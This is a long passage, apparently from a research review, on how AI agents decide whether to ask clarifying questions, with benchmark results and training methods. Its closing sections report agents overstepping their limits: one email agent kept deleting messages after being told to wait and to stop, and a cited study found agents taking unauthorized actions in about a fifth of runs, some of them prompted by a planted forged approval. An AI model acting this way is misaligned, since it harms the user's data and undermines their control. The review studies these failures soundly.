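How often a model asks in one experiment is also a poor predictor of how often it will ask in another. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues ran three of these models on office tasks from the same collection, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, even though the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Sonnet had asked in 79% of attempts in the earlier study.

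Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" for its 52%, which seems unfair because every session began with an incomplete request. A test of whether a model asks too much needs to distinguish useful questions from needless ones. HiL-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, tries to do this by penalising models both for asking too many questions and for failing to ask for help.

Deleting text also creates gaps that people wouldn't naturally leave. One of Pu and colleagues' tasks asks for a spreadsheet with every value centred in its cell. After the deletion, the instruction reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells," which is obviously missing something. A person who forgot to mention centring would probably have left out the whole sentence. The models may therefore notice real omissions less often than these deletions.

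### How much do the answers help?

Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Averaged over models, the results were:

| Type of task | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On average, asking questions recovered a little over half of the performance lost to missing details on the tool tasks, a third on code repair and a fifth on office work. Results varied widely between models. On code repair, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom asked, stayed at 79%. On tasks missing critical information, GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71% and Sonnet only from 45% to 48%. Sonnet did better without the information, but asking would probably still have helped it with the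 tasks it failed.

GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on the tool and office tasks. Pu and colleagues used a second language model to check the questions for faults. In the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked questions, the checker flagged their wording 97% of the time and judged that GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of the attempts where it asked any. Across models, the most common fault was putting several questions into one.

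Models take some account of how much a question will bother the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts at the tool tasks, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The improvement in its average score fell by only about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, so it mostly dropped the less useful questions. Under the value-of-information rule, a model should adjust in this way, although here it had to judge the penalty for asking from a sentence in its prompt.

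The simulated user knew every deleted detail and replied at once. Tang and colleagues found that real people often leave out the detail that matters. The gains from asking are therefore probably smaller in ordinary use, unless the assistant follows up on incomplete answers.

### Gaps that agents don't notice

A vague detail in an instruction can do more harm than a missing one. Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a phrase such as "the file" or "a specific shade of blue." On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 30% of the time after a deletion and 19% of the time with the vague phrase. They suggest that agents make a confident guess when given a vague phrase, but notice a complete omission more easily.

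In *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues studied this difference more systematically. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five newer models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and followed the constraints in the complete version.

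Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and software on the complete task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the success rate with the complete request.

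| Problem with the request | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25% | 13% | 32% |
| Missing goal | 13% | 32% | 37% |
| Ambiguous context | 28% | 12% | 34% |
| Missing context | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 34% | 6% | 37% |
| Missing constraints | 0% | 5% | 3% |

Without answers, agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. With answers, their estimated performance is higher when the goal is missing, because they were much more likely to ask about it. This supports Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents ask about obvious gaps but guess when the wording is vague.

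The estimates are optimistic in assuming that an answer restores all the missing information and that the agent did nothing wrong before asking. But agents might also have asked more if they had expected a reply. Huang and colleagues' published example requests don't invite questions, whereas Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking them.

Agents rarely asked about constraints. When constraints were missing, agents completed 78% of the tasks but broke an unstated rule every time. This is like the homeowner's electrician reading the letters on the kitchen table to look for the budget, then finishing the lights on schedule.

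The score of zero overstates how careless the agents were. In one scheduling task, the complete request bans access to private profiles and certain validation files. The version without constraints removes the ban, removes the warnings from the tools' descriptions, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." Few people would ask permission after reading that. The result is stronger evidence that agents can't infer an unmentioned ban than that they ignore limits they suspect. Agents are unlikely to ask about such limits, so it is safer for users who care about them to state them.

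### The software around the model

A model works as an agent inside a harness, the software that selects the information the model receives and carries out its actions. Huang and colleagues ran every model in four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 27% of runs in NullClaw and in 9–11% in the others.

The effect of the harness depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 11% of runs in NullClaw and 19% in OpenClaw. Moving a model to a new harness can therefore change how often it asks.

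Whether a user answers questions could also change which harness is best. On incomplete requests, Codex succeeded 22% of the time and NullClaw 20% when nobody answered. With answers, the estimates are 30% for Codex and 36% for NullClaw. A company that compared the two without a user to reply would choose Codex, even though NullClaw is estimated to do better when a user is available.

Huang and colleagues found that request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but this was almost entirely because of one harness, NullClaw. Average rates were nearly the same across the other three harnesses, where the choice of model mattered more. The experiment did not isolate which feature of NullClaw led to more questions.

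How an agent's work was organised had a smaller effect in Pu and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 asked in 80% of its attempts at office tasks when it had to make an explicit plan first, compared with 68–73% under three other methods. Planning may reveal missing details, but it didn't clearly improve the results. When questions were allowed, the agent solved about 37% of tasks with planning and about 40% with the simplest of the other methods.

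### When does an answer come too late?

An agent can ask a good question too late, after it has built half of the wrong thing. Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing by preventing the agent from asking questions and giving it the missing information at a fixed point in the work. They used 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks and four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for the tool tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2. Across all conditions and repeats, they did more than 6,000 runs.

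They expected the value of an answer to fall as more of the work comes to depend on the missing information. If $C_d(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depend on missing item $d$, their model sets an upper limit on what the answer is worth at time $t$:

$$\text{VoI}_d(t) \le \text{VoI}_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

A goal affects almost every action, so the value of clarifying it should drop quickly as the agent works. An input, such as the location of a file, affects fewer actions, and the agent might find it by looking around.

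The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The percentages in the headings show when the agent received the information, as a share of the number of actions it needed when given a complete request.

| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
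| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

For tool tasks with a missing goal, an answer received 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as a complete request, but by 30% an answer had lost three-quarters of its benefit. One task was to provide data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. When told early that this meant a CSV file, the agent produced one. By the halfway point, two of the three models described had begun preparing a different format and had to discard three to five actions.

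The steep drop from 0.78 to 0.50 comes from only 18 combinations of a task and a model, so it reflects a difference of five successes (14 versus 9). The tool tasks also took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the work" was the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. The result supports settling the goal almost immediately in a short task, but it doesn't show that an agent with 1,000 actions ahead of it can safely wait 100 actions to do so.

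On code repair, information that arrived 90% of the way through a task still helped, including information about constraints, where success was 0.68 with it and 0.56 without it. This contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that any answer arriving after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. The clearest example of harm was on tool tasks, where late information about inputs lowered success from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases out of 28. Late answers may help more with code because an agent can go back and edit what it has written, whereas the formula treats work already done as impossible to undo.

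On the office tasks, when a request left out the goal, the timing of the clarification made little difference. Agents succeeded in only 20% of cases even with the complete request, so clarification could not help much.

This makes it hard to judge the timing of the questions in the 300 free sessions, which all used office tasks. GPT-5.2 first asked, on average, 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from the short tool tasks. The sessions do show that these models often started work before asking, although they had been warned in their prompt that something might be missing. Asking more didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Sonnet in 11%.

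### Do more capable models ask better?

Doing a task well and finding out which task someone wants are related but separate abilities. All 14 models in Dai and colleagues' study scored between 81% and 88% on shopping tasks with complete instructions, but they differed almost threefold in how highly they ranked the right product after talking to a vague user. Ability at the task explained 43% of the differences between models in how well they identified what the user wanted on office work, and 50% on command-line work.

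Larger models didn't consistently do better. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 identified 54% of the products from abstract requests, while the 397-billion-parameter version identified 24%. On command-line tasks, the largest Qwen model was right more often than the smallest, but it was also confidently wrong more often, in 18% of conversations compared with 5%.

Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Models may be more likely to notice what they don't know if they can reason before replying, so these results probably underestimate what the models can do at their normal settings. The results are better evidence about quick replies than about the long reasoning developers now use for difficult work.

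The newer models Huang and colleagues tested show the same separation between the two abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete requests, about 84% and 83%. With incomplete requests and no answers, Sol came fourth at 17% and Luna came last at 14%, both behind DeepSeek V4 Flash at 25%. Estimated answers would raise Sol to 27% and Luna to 18%, but their ranks would stay the same.

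None of these four experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, which came out later. These newer models may well ask better questions, but a higher rate of asking wouldn't be enough to show it, because a model can ask many questions without favouring the useful ones, as in Tang and colleagues' planning study.

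## Why do models guess, and what makes them ask?

To train a model with human feedback, developers usually show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Suppose one reply to "make the kitchen brighter" is a complete plan for strip lights, and the other asks whether the homeowner means the worktop or the whole room. A rater can judge the plan immediately but can't see what the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore prefer a complete answer, even if it assumes too much, and that training on their choices teaches models to guess.

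Suppose 60% of raters would have meant the worktop if they had made the request. Every rater prefers a plan that fits what they meant over a question, and a question over a plan that doesn't fit. Raters then choose the strip lights over the question in 60% of comparisons, so a model trained towards the more popular reply learns to guess. The guess is wrong for 40% of homeowners, while a question followed by the right plan would have suited nearly all of them.

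Zhang and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation, and most of the evidence for it is indirect. They used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons between single replies to pick the best of several clarifying questions. Training on its picks raised the accuracy of one small model's final answers by 2.4 points out of 100 and changed two others by less than a point. Choosing the training questions by the answers they led to raised all three by 5 to 7 points. Ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which question is useful. The experiment doesn't show that these ratings are higher for answers than for questions, because the reward model only compared questions with each other.

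*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites more direct evidence for the claim. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions, though a correlation can't show that the raters' preferences were responsible. Overconfidence could produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that RLHF makes models overconfident, and an overconfident assistant will underestimate the value of asking.

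Models can also avoid asking a question by hedging. *Overcoming RLHF*, a 2024 paper, describes chatbots that give long, hedged replies to underspecified requests when a question would have helped.

Benchmarks may also encourage guessing. Dai and colleagues point out that developers mainly test models on tasks with complete instructions. A clarifying question has no value on such a task, and if the test has no user to reply, asking can only waste a turn. A developer who picks the model version with the best scores therefore has no reason to pick the one that asks. This explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it.

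### Copying people who ask

The most direct remedy is to show a model examples of good questions. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) used 611 vague questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries labelled with their possible meanings. People wrote a clarifying question for each and replied to it in several ways, producing 1,771 short dialogues. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these dialogues and on 12,311 clear questions with direct answers.

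When someone asked the resulting model "Who invented computers?", it asked whether they meant the first mechanical computer, the first electronic one, the transistor or programming languages. The user said the first digital computer, and the model answered "John V. Atanasoff". On vague questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a version that could only answer directly. On clear questions, both scored about 24%.

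Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model rarely asked about clear questions, but it answered 44.6% of the vague ones without asking. They suspected the cause was the training data, which contained 20 times as many clear questions as vague ones. When they used equal numbers, the model answered only 7.1% of the vague questions without asking. But its answers got worse, probably because it had only 611 direct answers to learn from. An imbalance in the training examples can thus make a model guess, even if no rater compares its replies.

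### Judging a question by what follows

If raters undervalue questions because they can't see the rest of the conversation, developers can let the conversation continue before anyone scores the question. Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated users. In one of their examples, the right answer depends on which sport the user means by "football". For each query, they simulated one user for every answer that human annotators had given. Each user replied to the clarifying question, and the model then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

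Compared with training on the single-reply reward model's picks, this improved the three models' final answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Those versions always asked. A version that could either ask or answer learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask. It asked about 60% of the time and scored only 3 to 4 points above models that never asked. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It was somewhat better at predicting when its own direct answer would be right, which is arguably what the decision should depend on.

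Andukuri and colleagues scored questions by whether they made an ideal answer easier to produce. Their method, STaR-GATE, uses three language models. One plays a user with a detailed personality. Another, called the oracle, reads the description of that personality and writes an ideal answer to the user's request. The third, the model in training, sees only the request and has to ask the user questions. For a pasta recipe, it might ask about diet and favourite sauces.

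For each pairing of a request and a personality, the model holds ten conversations. The method keeps the conversation $s$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

where $t$ is the request, $g$ is the oracle's answer and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original, untrained model gives to that answer after reading the conversation. The researchers fine-tune the model on the conversations they keep, then repeat the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks.

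When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on its questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they also trained it on the oracle's answers, it began to make up facts about users, because those answers contained details that the conversation had never revealed. Training it on its own answers instead of the oracle's worked. STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when not to ask, since every training conversation includes questions.

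Both methods score a conversation by its final answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also counted what the conversation demanded of the user. To score a reply $m$, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue and average the results:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\,\big]$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the conversation achieves the user's goal, $n$ is its length in tokens (the pieces of words that models process), λ sets the penalty for length, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. In one example, the user wants an article about optimism. An ordinary model drafts one immediately, while the trained model first asks about the tone.

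The table compares a small Llama model before training, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and one of the trained versions.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The prompt helped, but it also made the model ask unnecessary questions. Training improved results further and shortened the conversations. Wu and colleagues also report that the model was rated much more interactive, though this is less impressive because the training reward included a similar rating.

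They then had 201 people write documents with an anonymous assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time.

Wu and colleagues trained a version of their model with the same kinds of reward, but scored each reply immediately instead of simulating what came next. On the document task, it did worse than the versions trained with simulation. This supports the idea that judging replies one at a time discourages useful questions and leads models to guess, although the scores came from automatic measures instead of human raters.

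### Telling the model how unwelcome a question is

Someone driving a car may prefer one short question to a long list of possibilities, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, a Google study from December 2025, therefore trained a model that takes the user's tolerance as an input. It can answer directly, list answers to several readings, or ask first. Its reward is

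$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n_{\text{questions}} - \beta\, n_{\text{words}}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question and β the penalty for each word in the final answer. The prompt states both penalties.

One of their queries is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won. It could mean the men's team or the women's. Suppose the model knows both answers and is 90% sure that the user means the men's. A direct answer takes one word and a list takes nine. The expected rewards are then:

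| Penalties | Answer directly | List both | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 5 | 85 | 55 | **93** |
| α = 20, β = 0.1 | 89.9 | **99.1** | 79.9 |
| α = 20, β = 5 | **85** | 55 | 75 |

The best move changes even though the model's belief stays the same. This follows the same value-of-information rule, except that the model learns from experience when to ask instead of calculating the value of each question.

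Training uses self-play, in which one copy of Google's Gemma 2 model plays the user and another plays the assistant. For each query, the researchers generate conversations with different penalties and different intended meanings. They average each strategy's reward over all the meanings the user might have had, because if they rewarded the best single conversation, a lucky guess would score higher than a sensible question. They then choose the best strategy for each pair of penalties and train the assistant on the best conversations that used it. They do this three times.

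They tested the result on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports. The table shows the average reward across nine pairs of penalties.

| Assistant | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason about the penalties | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
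| Always asks first | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained by self-play | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best strategy in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

Prompting alone didn't make the model respond sensibly to the penalties. On AmbigQA, the model with the simplest prompt asked clarifying questions on about 67% of ambiguous queries and 65% of clear ones, and it asked more often when the penalty for asking went up. So a model without this training can ask many questions without limiting them to the requests that need them. After training, it asked less as the penalty rose, even at penalties it hadn't been trained on.

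Better-timed questions explain only part of the improvement. On clear PACIFIC questions, the trained model's accuracy was 8 points higher than that of the model that always answered directly, so it had probably also become better at reading the tables. The method also doesn't specify where the penalties come from. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from the user's feedback, in which case the assistant would have to learn two hidden quantities, the penalties and the user's goal.

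### Giving credit to the question itself

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with a method called CIGAsk. It gives each question credit for how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

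Here $y^*$ is the right answer, $u_t$ is the user's reply, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the question, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a copy of the model that doesn't change during training.

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that relied on prompting asked for "more context". The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. CIGAsk's model asked which period the user meant, and gave the right figure after the user answered "December 31, 2019". Suppose the frozen copy gave that figure a 50% chance before the reply and 95% after it. The question then scores log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64, which the method multiplies by 0.3. The request for more context scores close to zero because the user's reply added no information.

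Unlike the information gain described earlier, this credit goes only to information that points to the right answer, so a question about an irrelevant detail gets no credit. Questions can be scored this way because the right answer is known during training.

The credit applies only to questions the model actually asks, so a model that never asks would learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus based on human labels of which requests are ambiguous:

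| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus for asking is 0.6 higher than the bonus for staying silent when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 lower when it is clear, so a missed question lowers the bonus twice as much as a needless one. The total reward is the accuracy of the final answer plus the credit and the bonus. For each request, the algorithm samples five conversations and makes the moves in the better ones more likely.

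Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on PACIFIC, with GPT-4o playing the user. The table shows how each part of the reward affected the larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and credit | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
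| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Single-reply ratings don't easily explain the first row. That model's reward depended on the answer at the end of the conversation, after any questions, yet it still hardly ever asked one. One likely reason is its starting point. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on about 1,300 example dialogues, after which it asked no questions in testing. If a model almost never asks questions, reinforcement learning has few to reward. Scoring whole conversations removes a reason to guess, but it may not be enough to get a model to ask.

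Freezing the copy that gives out the credit also mattered. When the model in training scored its own questions, accuracy fell to 0.607.

The full method still produced many needless questions. The model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests in PACIFIC and 26% of the clear ones. Because only 16% of the requests are ambiguous, about 61% of the model's questions were unnecessary. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2, it asked for clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones, so roughly 17% of its questions were unnecessary. The choice of starting model seems to matter a great deal, but each figure comes from a single training run.

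On Gemma 2, CIGAsk was also more accurate than the self-play method (0.774 versus 0.726). This comparison favours CIGAsk, because the self-play result averages over settings in which asking a question carried a 20-point penalty and the model was right not to ask.

### How much of the gap to people did training close?

In these experiments, the user knows exactly what they want, and one good question often suffices. The Stanford shopping test is harder because the simulated user starts with only a vague idea of what they want. Dai and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3.5 model on this task, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. The reward was a version of their score that gives partial credit for near misses.

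| Result on new abstract requests | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Confident and right | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Confident and wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

The change in the model's confidence is more striking than the change in its accuracy. When the model was confident, it was right about 17% of the time before reinforcement learning and about 47% afterward. If an assistant's confidence predicts whether it is right, the assistant can use it to decide whether to keep asking questions.

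The trained models didn't use it that way. They ended conversations sooner and reduced their uncertainty less overall than the untrained model did. They had become better at judging what they didn't know, but they stopped before finding it out.

The model still did much worse than people after training. On the five products that people had identified 48% of the time, it scored 26.6% before any training, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. Training made no clear difference on these requests, which were more concrete than the ones in the table.

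### Keeping a list of possible goals

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the software around it. One example is GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), which the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported and describes in its 2025 report *Humility by Design*. According to the foundation, GOOD prompts an agent to list the goals a user might have, rank them, ask questions and act only once it has reduced its uncertainty.

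The paper behind the summary is more modest. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, begin with a weakness of the standard assistance game, in which the user has one fixed goal from a known set. They replace θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after a question. Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so GOOD approximates a solution with calls to a language model. After each exchange, it goes through four steps:

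1. It proposes new sets of goals that would fit the conversation, including goals the user has only implied.
2. It removes goals that now look unlikely or that it has already achieved.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs, asking the language model which is more likely.
4. It passes the ranked list to the part of the system that decides whether to act or keep talking.

In each comparison, a set gets two points for a win or two points against for a loss. In a tie, both sets get one point for if both seem likely, or one point against if neither does. A set's score is its points for divided by its total points, so a set with three wins, one loss and one favourable tie has 7 points for and 2 against, and scores 7/9, or 0.78. GOOD treats a set as likely if its score is high enough and rests on enough comparisons. It also shows the agent the less likely sets, so that the agent can ask about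 them. No fixed rule keeps the agent from acting while it is unsure, contrary to the foundation's summary.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method always found it, while a model asked to pick the most likely one found it about 60% of the time. When the system had to write its own candidates, it was right 33% of the time, no better than a model that answered directly. Good ranking can't help if the right goal isn't on the list, and the ranking step can't detect that it is missing. The robot in inverse reward design had the same problem.

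They also tried the full system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat an agent that simply reread the conversation, though it needed more calls to the language model. Language models gave most of the scores, but smaller checks with people ranked the methods similarly. The list may be the more lasting benefit, because users can read an entry such as "no dairy" and notice if it is wrong.

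### Lessons from an artificial user

Almost all of these methods simulate the user with a language model, and an assistant can learn that model's habits. When Andukuri and colleagues tested STaR-GATE with different models playing the user, its questions still helped, but the share of tasks on which GPT-4 preferred its answers fell from 72% to 65% and 62%.

Training with a poor simulated user can make an assistant less accurate. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user, performance barely dropped. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. They checked eight of the smaller simulator's replies by hand and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to want. Training gave good questions little reward because the simulator answered them badly.

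A competent simulator can also teach an assistant something that isn't true of people. Li and colleagues told theirs to reply in under 20 words, to answer only the point the assistant had asked about, and to push back if a question was vague. An assistant trained with this simulator will learn to ask narrow questions. A real homeowner might respond to "What bothers you about the kitchen?" with three useful complaints at once, but an open question never gets an answer like that in training.

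Suh and colleagues' experiments give a reason to take this seriously, since people preferred the trained assistant only when the simulated user in its training had itself been trained on real messages. CollabLLM's results seem to point the other way. People were more satisfied with it even though it was trained with an ordinary language model told to play a user. But the participants in CollabLLM's study were all writing documents, while Suh and colleagues tested a wider mix of tasks. Role-playing models may be good enough for training on some kinds of work and not others.

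It is harder to tell whether the skill carries over to new subjects. CIGAsk also worked on two other sets of questions, but the researchers trained a new model for each. When they gave the PACIFIC-trained model unfamiliar trivia and search queries, it asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of them, respectively. They take this as evidence that it doesn't ask too much. But the search queries came from the same source as AmbigQA, whose annotators judged about 56% of the queries they examined to be ambiguous. Many of those ambiguities are slight, and a direct answer is often fine. Even so, the model may be missing many ambiguous questions on other subjects, though it asked for clarification on 87% of those about financial reports.

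## What happens when deployed agents act without asking?

In February 2026, Summer Yue gave access to her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. Fortune (2026) describes her as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research." Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced her account of what happened.

Yue asked the agent to suggest which messages it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting messages anyway. She told it to stop three times within about three minutes, while it ran commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was working.

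A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue said that the same routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, because Yue had already said what she wanted and the agent didn't follow it. Her explanation is plausible but incomplete, since compaction doesn't account for the three later orders. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." That reply is weak evidence that it remembered, because her question had just told it what the instruction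 was.

### Permission and clarification

An agent asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants, and uses a permission prompt to check whether it has the authority to take a step. "Do you want more light on the worktop or in the whole room?" is a clarifying question, while "May I pay the electrician's deposit from your account?" is a request for permission. An agent can know which electrician the homeowner wants but have no authority to pay, or have authority to spend the budget but not know which lights to buy.

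A confident prediction that someone would say yes is different from their having said it. The off-switch game treats the two alike, because a person's answer matters there only for what it reveals about the value of the action. In the game, an assistant that is 99% sure the homeowner would approve the deposit gains almost nothing by asking.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like Yue's. Emily asks an agent to recommend emails to archive or delete, but it archives several threads and deletes a few messages itself. The deleted messages were promotions, so she lost nothing important, but the agent had made a decision she had kept for herself.

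### How often do agents exceed their authority?

For this October 2026 study, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. They expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, a test of whether the agent finished, and a list of actions the user hadn't authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then reports the right fix.

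The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish without it. Every task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The 14 kinds of pressure include:

- an instruction that doesn't say where to stop
- an old instruction that still seems to apply
- an unrelated but urgent item next to the task
- a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut
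- so much material that an early detail about the limits gets lost, as Yue thinks happened with her inbox

Two of the 14 are malicious, such as a forged approval planted in a document.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in three harnesses, at low or high reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 set-up.

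| Comparison | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstep would or wouldn't cause direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent did or didn't ask the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The first two differences could be due to chance. The third suggests that defences against attackers won't solve the problem, because agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the task doesn't show that an agent behaved well.

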